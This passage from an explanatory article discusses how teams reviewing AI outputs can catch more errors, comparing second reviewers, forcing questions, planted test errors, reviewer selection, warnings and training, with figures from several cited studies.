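The split takes about three more hours. It halves the number of false flags, but the team misses as many errors as before, because the second person wrongly clears as many errors as the judge catches by flagging more. A perfect second person would reduce the total to 17.

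The team could instead spend the three hours having someone reread about a quarter of the 932 outputs that the single reviewer accepted. These would contain about 5 of the 20 missed errors, and a reader who caught 60% of them would find 3. The actual number may be lower, since the errors that the first reviewer missed will probably be hard for the second reader to spot too. The second reader would also wrongly flag about nine correct outputs.

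### Making both answers equally laborious

In the threshold rule, the effort of flagging matters only if it exceeds the effort of accepting. If both take the same effort, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 0.53 back to 0.33. A form could aim to equalise the effort by asking reviewers to enter the right value whether they accept or flag.

However, copying 533 from the screen is quicker than finding a different number, so people would still save effort by accepting. The form could make the effort more equal by asking for the row, column and unit of the right figure, which would also make reviewers look at the table. At ten seconds per output, this would add 2.8 hours to a review of 1,000 outputs. If 50 of the outputs were wrong, reviewers would spend 95% of that time on correct outputs.

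No trial has tested this remedy either. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, used the opposite arrangement. They gave 36 Estonian secondary-school students maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Students had to solve a puzzle themselves only if they rejected the answer. The students accepted 52% of the wrong answers. They all worked under the same arrangement, so we can't tell how often they accepted an answer to avoid solving the puzzle.

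### Making repairs easier

Researchers have tested easier ways to correct errors, though they measured the effort saved rather than the number of errors caught. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to correct meal records like those an AI produces from photographs. The researchers had planned most of the mistakes in advance, such as recording almond milk as dairy milk or leaving out cooking oil.

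With the usual method, participants searched the MyFitnessPal app's food database, picked an entry and set the amount. With the new method, they told an AI what was wrong by typing, speaking or choosing from suggested corrections. The AI then rewrote the record, and they checked the result. Each participant corrected five records with each method.

| | Searching the database | Telling the AI |
|---|---|---|
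| Median workload rating (0 to 100) | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Average time for five records | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Average clicks for five records | 43.7 | 21.4 |
| Average error in calories | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

The new method reduced clicks by 51% but time by only 21%, perhaps because people still had to wait for the AI and check its work. Of the 30 participants, 27 preferred it.

Everyone used the database method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The two methods also used different food databases and software, which makes the difference in calories especially hard to attribute to how people made corrections.

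A bigger limitation is that participants had a card telling them what the food was, what it contained and how the cook had prepared it, so they only had to judge the portion from the photograph. The experiment therefore tested how easily people can make corrections they already know are needed, not whether they notice errors or would leave fewer uncorrected.

The threshold rule suggests a modest effect. If the effort of correcting falls in proportion to the time saved, it drops from 3 to about 2.4 in the earlier example, and the threshold for flagging drops from 0.53 to 0.49. If effort falls in proportion to the number of clicks, the threshold drops to 0.43. Huang and colleagues' model of delegation also predicted that making correction easier would change little.

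With the new method, users also do less correcting but have more to check. When the AI changes dairy milk to almond milk, it also updates the portion and the nutrients, and it may alter something the user wanted to keep. Liu and colleagues let users compare the new record with the old one but did not measure how often users missed an unwanted change. Participants rated the new method higher for trust and for confidence in the corrected record (medians of 4 out of 5, compared with 3). If thinking well of a system makes people check less, an easier and more pleasant way of correcting errors could lead them to miss some of the errors it introduces.

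### Making reviewers think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people and makes them think before they go on. Medicine and aviation have long used them, for example in checklists. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI compared with simply explaining its suggestions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

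Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions in AI-assisted writing with 214 people. An AI supplied a plan and a draft for each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers put an error into each of three plans and made the drafts follow those plans. One plan contained a wrong step, another lacked an essential step, and the third had irrelevant steps.

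Participants judged how ready the work was, completed the forcing step for their group, and then judged the work again:

- One group only clicked a "Proceed" button.
- The "assumptions" group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- The "what if" group chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group answered both the "assumptions" and the "what if" questions.

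The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't increase mental workload. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that combining it with the "what if" question may be ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that relied on users' opinions might choose the weaker design.

Participants' thinking styles and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgements, but overreliance depended mainly on which question they had to answer. This gives some support for changing the task rather than the reviewers. It isn't a direct test of attitude, though, since people can be familiar with AI and dislike it.

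A forcing question suits a few long documents better than many short ones. At 20 seconds per output, it would add 5.6 hours to a review of 1,000 outputs, and people who answer the same question 1,000 times will probably stop thinking about it. A form could ask the question only when a reviewer is about to accept an output. This would help offset the extra work of flagging an error, though it would save no time on the many correct outputs. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test this version, because they asked their questions before the final judgement.

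### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A team can also withhold the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the forcing functions that reduce overreliance. Withholding the answer addresses inattention and anchoring, because the AI's answer can't influence the reviewer's first judgment.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, shows why having people answer before they see the AI's answer might help. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes than people who saw one. But this result doesn't show what happens when people see the AI's answer after giving their own, and they may still abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Recording first answers would at least let the team see how often this happens.

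The main drawback of having reviewers produce their own answer before seeing the AI's is that they lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Someone who extracts an emissions figure first has already done the whole job. Similarly, a doctor would have to write the clinical note themselves.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper arrangement at the language-learning company Duolingo. The company had about 195,000 short texts with unreliable labels for characteristics of the speaker, such as age or diet. The researchers compared the labels with a language model's answers and used the disagreements to choose a few thousand texts for relabelling. Annotators labelled these texts before considering any model outputs. A senior expert audited a random sample of their labels and reviewed selected cases where the annotators disagreed with a model.

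Gao and colleagues designed the process this way partly because Schroeder and colleagues had shown that suggestions change people's labels. Gao's group did not compare it with a process where annotators saw the model's answers first, so we know that a company can run such a process but not how many errors it prevents. The process also misses any error that the model and the original annotator both made, because it selects texts where the two disagree.

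### Breaking the question into parts

Reviewers who find it hard to judge a whole output may be able to judge parts of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took difficult questions that GPT-5-mini had answered with little confidence and had the model split each into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered the ones it was confident about itself, passed about 20% to people, and combined the results into a final answer.

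| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | +25 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | +18 |
| Facts that people can look up | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −42 |

These figures are rough, since the test used only 122 questions across eight sets. The largest gain is also weak evidence about human checking, because the model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions about long texts to people.

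The failure to detect deception is easier to explain, because the model split each conversation into questions about its subject, such as gardening, and none covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Splitting a question can help only if one of the parts covers what might be wrong. A form for emissions figures could have separate questions on whether the number covers the whole company, is an absolute amount and is in tonnes. This might help reviewers catch the error that broke the rules, which most of them missed, but they would have to answer several questions about every figure.

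Xu and colleagues also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On the others, the 5-point rise was not statistically significant. They say that splitting the questions avoided this imbalance because people did not see the model's answers to the smaller questions, but according to their description of the method, people did see them. The benefit of splitting questions may therefore not come from hiding the AI's answers.

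### Planting known errors

A team can adopt any of these designs and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss. Megalokonomou, who worked on the experiment with Greek teachers, told Monash Business School that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". Beck and colleagues suggest placing deliberately altered items throughout a task to see whether reviewers detect them.

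Suppose a team adds 50 known errors to its 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers catch 30 of those errors. If they also catch 30 real errors, the outputs probably contained about 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. This estimate is rough. Catching 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from 46% to 72%, so between 12 and 35 real errors could easily remain.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the real ones. A team that planted only misspellings, which people usually caught in the emissions experiment, would greatly underestimate how often its reviewers missed errors that break the rules.

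Reviewing 50 extra items at 48 seconds each takes 40 minutes, and the team has to remove them all afterwards. Planting errors might also make people more careful. If reviewers know that the team has raised the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 15%, they have a better reason to check, because 15% is above the level that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example. But they may also flag more correct outputs as wrong.

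No experiment described so far tested whether planting errors has this effect. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might help, since feedback combined with a bonus helped in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

### Choosing the reviewers

If reviewers' attitudes affect how many errors they miss, a team could consider attitudes when recruiting reviewers. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring relevant attitudes in advance and choosing a group with diverse attitudes. If this isn't possible, they recommend a large, demographically varied group, whose attitudes may also vary. They did not test whether diverse groups catch more errors.

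Most of the benefit of a mixed panel would probably come from having a second reviewer, whatever that person's attitude. Suppose an enthusiast accepts 37% of wrong outputs and a sceptic 30%, a gap similar to the one in the emissions experiment. The team looks again at any output that either reviewer flags. If the reviewers miss errors independently, two enthusiasts would both miss 14% of the errors, a mixed pair 11% and two sceptics 9%. Adding a second enthusiast therefore helps much more than then replacing the second enthusiast with a sceptic. Any pair would take twice as long as one reviewer and raise more false flags. In practice, pairs would also miss more errors than these figures suggest, because people tend to miss the same difficult ones.

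Choosing only sceptical reviewers is more controversial, because they also reject more correct outputs. When errors are rare, this may be acceptable for checking drug doses, but it makes little sense for checking street names.

Refusing people work because of their opinions about AI may also be unfair. In Novotny and colleagues' German sample, favourable attitudes were more common among younger and better-educated people, so a cut-off score would exclude them more often. Applicants could also avoid exclusion by pretending to be sceptical.

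A questionnaire may not identify the best reviewers. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, found that French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI, including their attitudes toward it and trust in it, did not robustly predict how they handled the technology.

Choosing reviewers for what they know seems more promising. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw a wrong label from the AI got the answer wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited on Prolific. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Puppart and Aru, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Neither comparison proves that knowledge made the difference, but a team can choose good reviewers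 without knowing the cause. It can give all candidates the same set of outputs with planted errors and select those who review them best, counting false flags as well as missed errors. Such a test is fairer and harder to fake than asking candidates for their opinions.

### Warnings and short training

A team could also try to make its existing reviewers more sceptical. The easiest way is to add a warning, but *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people may stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. They may also trust the system more, because they take the warning as a sign that it is honest about its limits.

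*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments on a stronger instruction, with 131 participants in total. People sorted images, for example into real and fake photographs, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice got worse for part of the task. Participants told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Surprisingly, trust rose and distrust fell in both groups after the advice got worse, and these changes did not differ between the groups.

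Puppart and Aru instead tried explaining the AI to students. Before the puzzles, some read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction.

| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Appropriate decisions (calculated) | 62.5% | 57.2% |

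The text made students reject significantly more right answers, but the drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. With only 36 students, the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit either. The 95% interval for the change in wrong answers accepted runs from a drop of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13.

Other trials, like the one in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 trial by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. A general instruction to be sceptical may just make people more willing to flag everything because, unlike Chiang and Yin's warning, it doesn't explain when to expect errors.

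Training that includes practice may work better than reading. Clerc and colleagues studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on language models. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

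Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%), but that difference was not statistically significant. When they used a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems. So they seem to have become better at judging quality, not just more suspicious.

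The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but were absent for the test. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts beyond two days, or whether adults reviewing work would benefit similarly. The workshop taught both facts about AI and a habit of checking, so the results don't show that a change of attitude caused the effect.

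Changing how people see an AI can change how much they rely on it, at least in writing tasks. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on an AI presented as having values. But people who rely less on an AI may also reject more of its good suggestions, so lower reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on awareness. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. The trials of warnings and short texts give little reason to expect that awareness alone will reduce undercorrection. The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them. Whether the duty already binds a provider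 depends on the outcome of that proposal and on the type of system.
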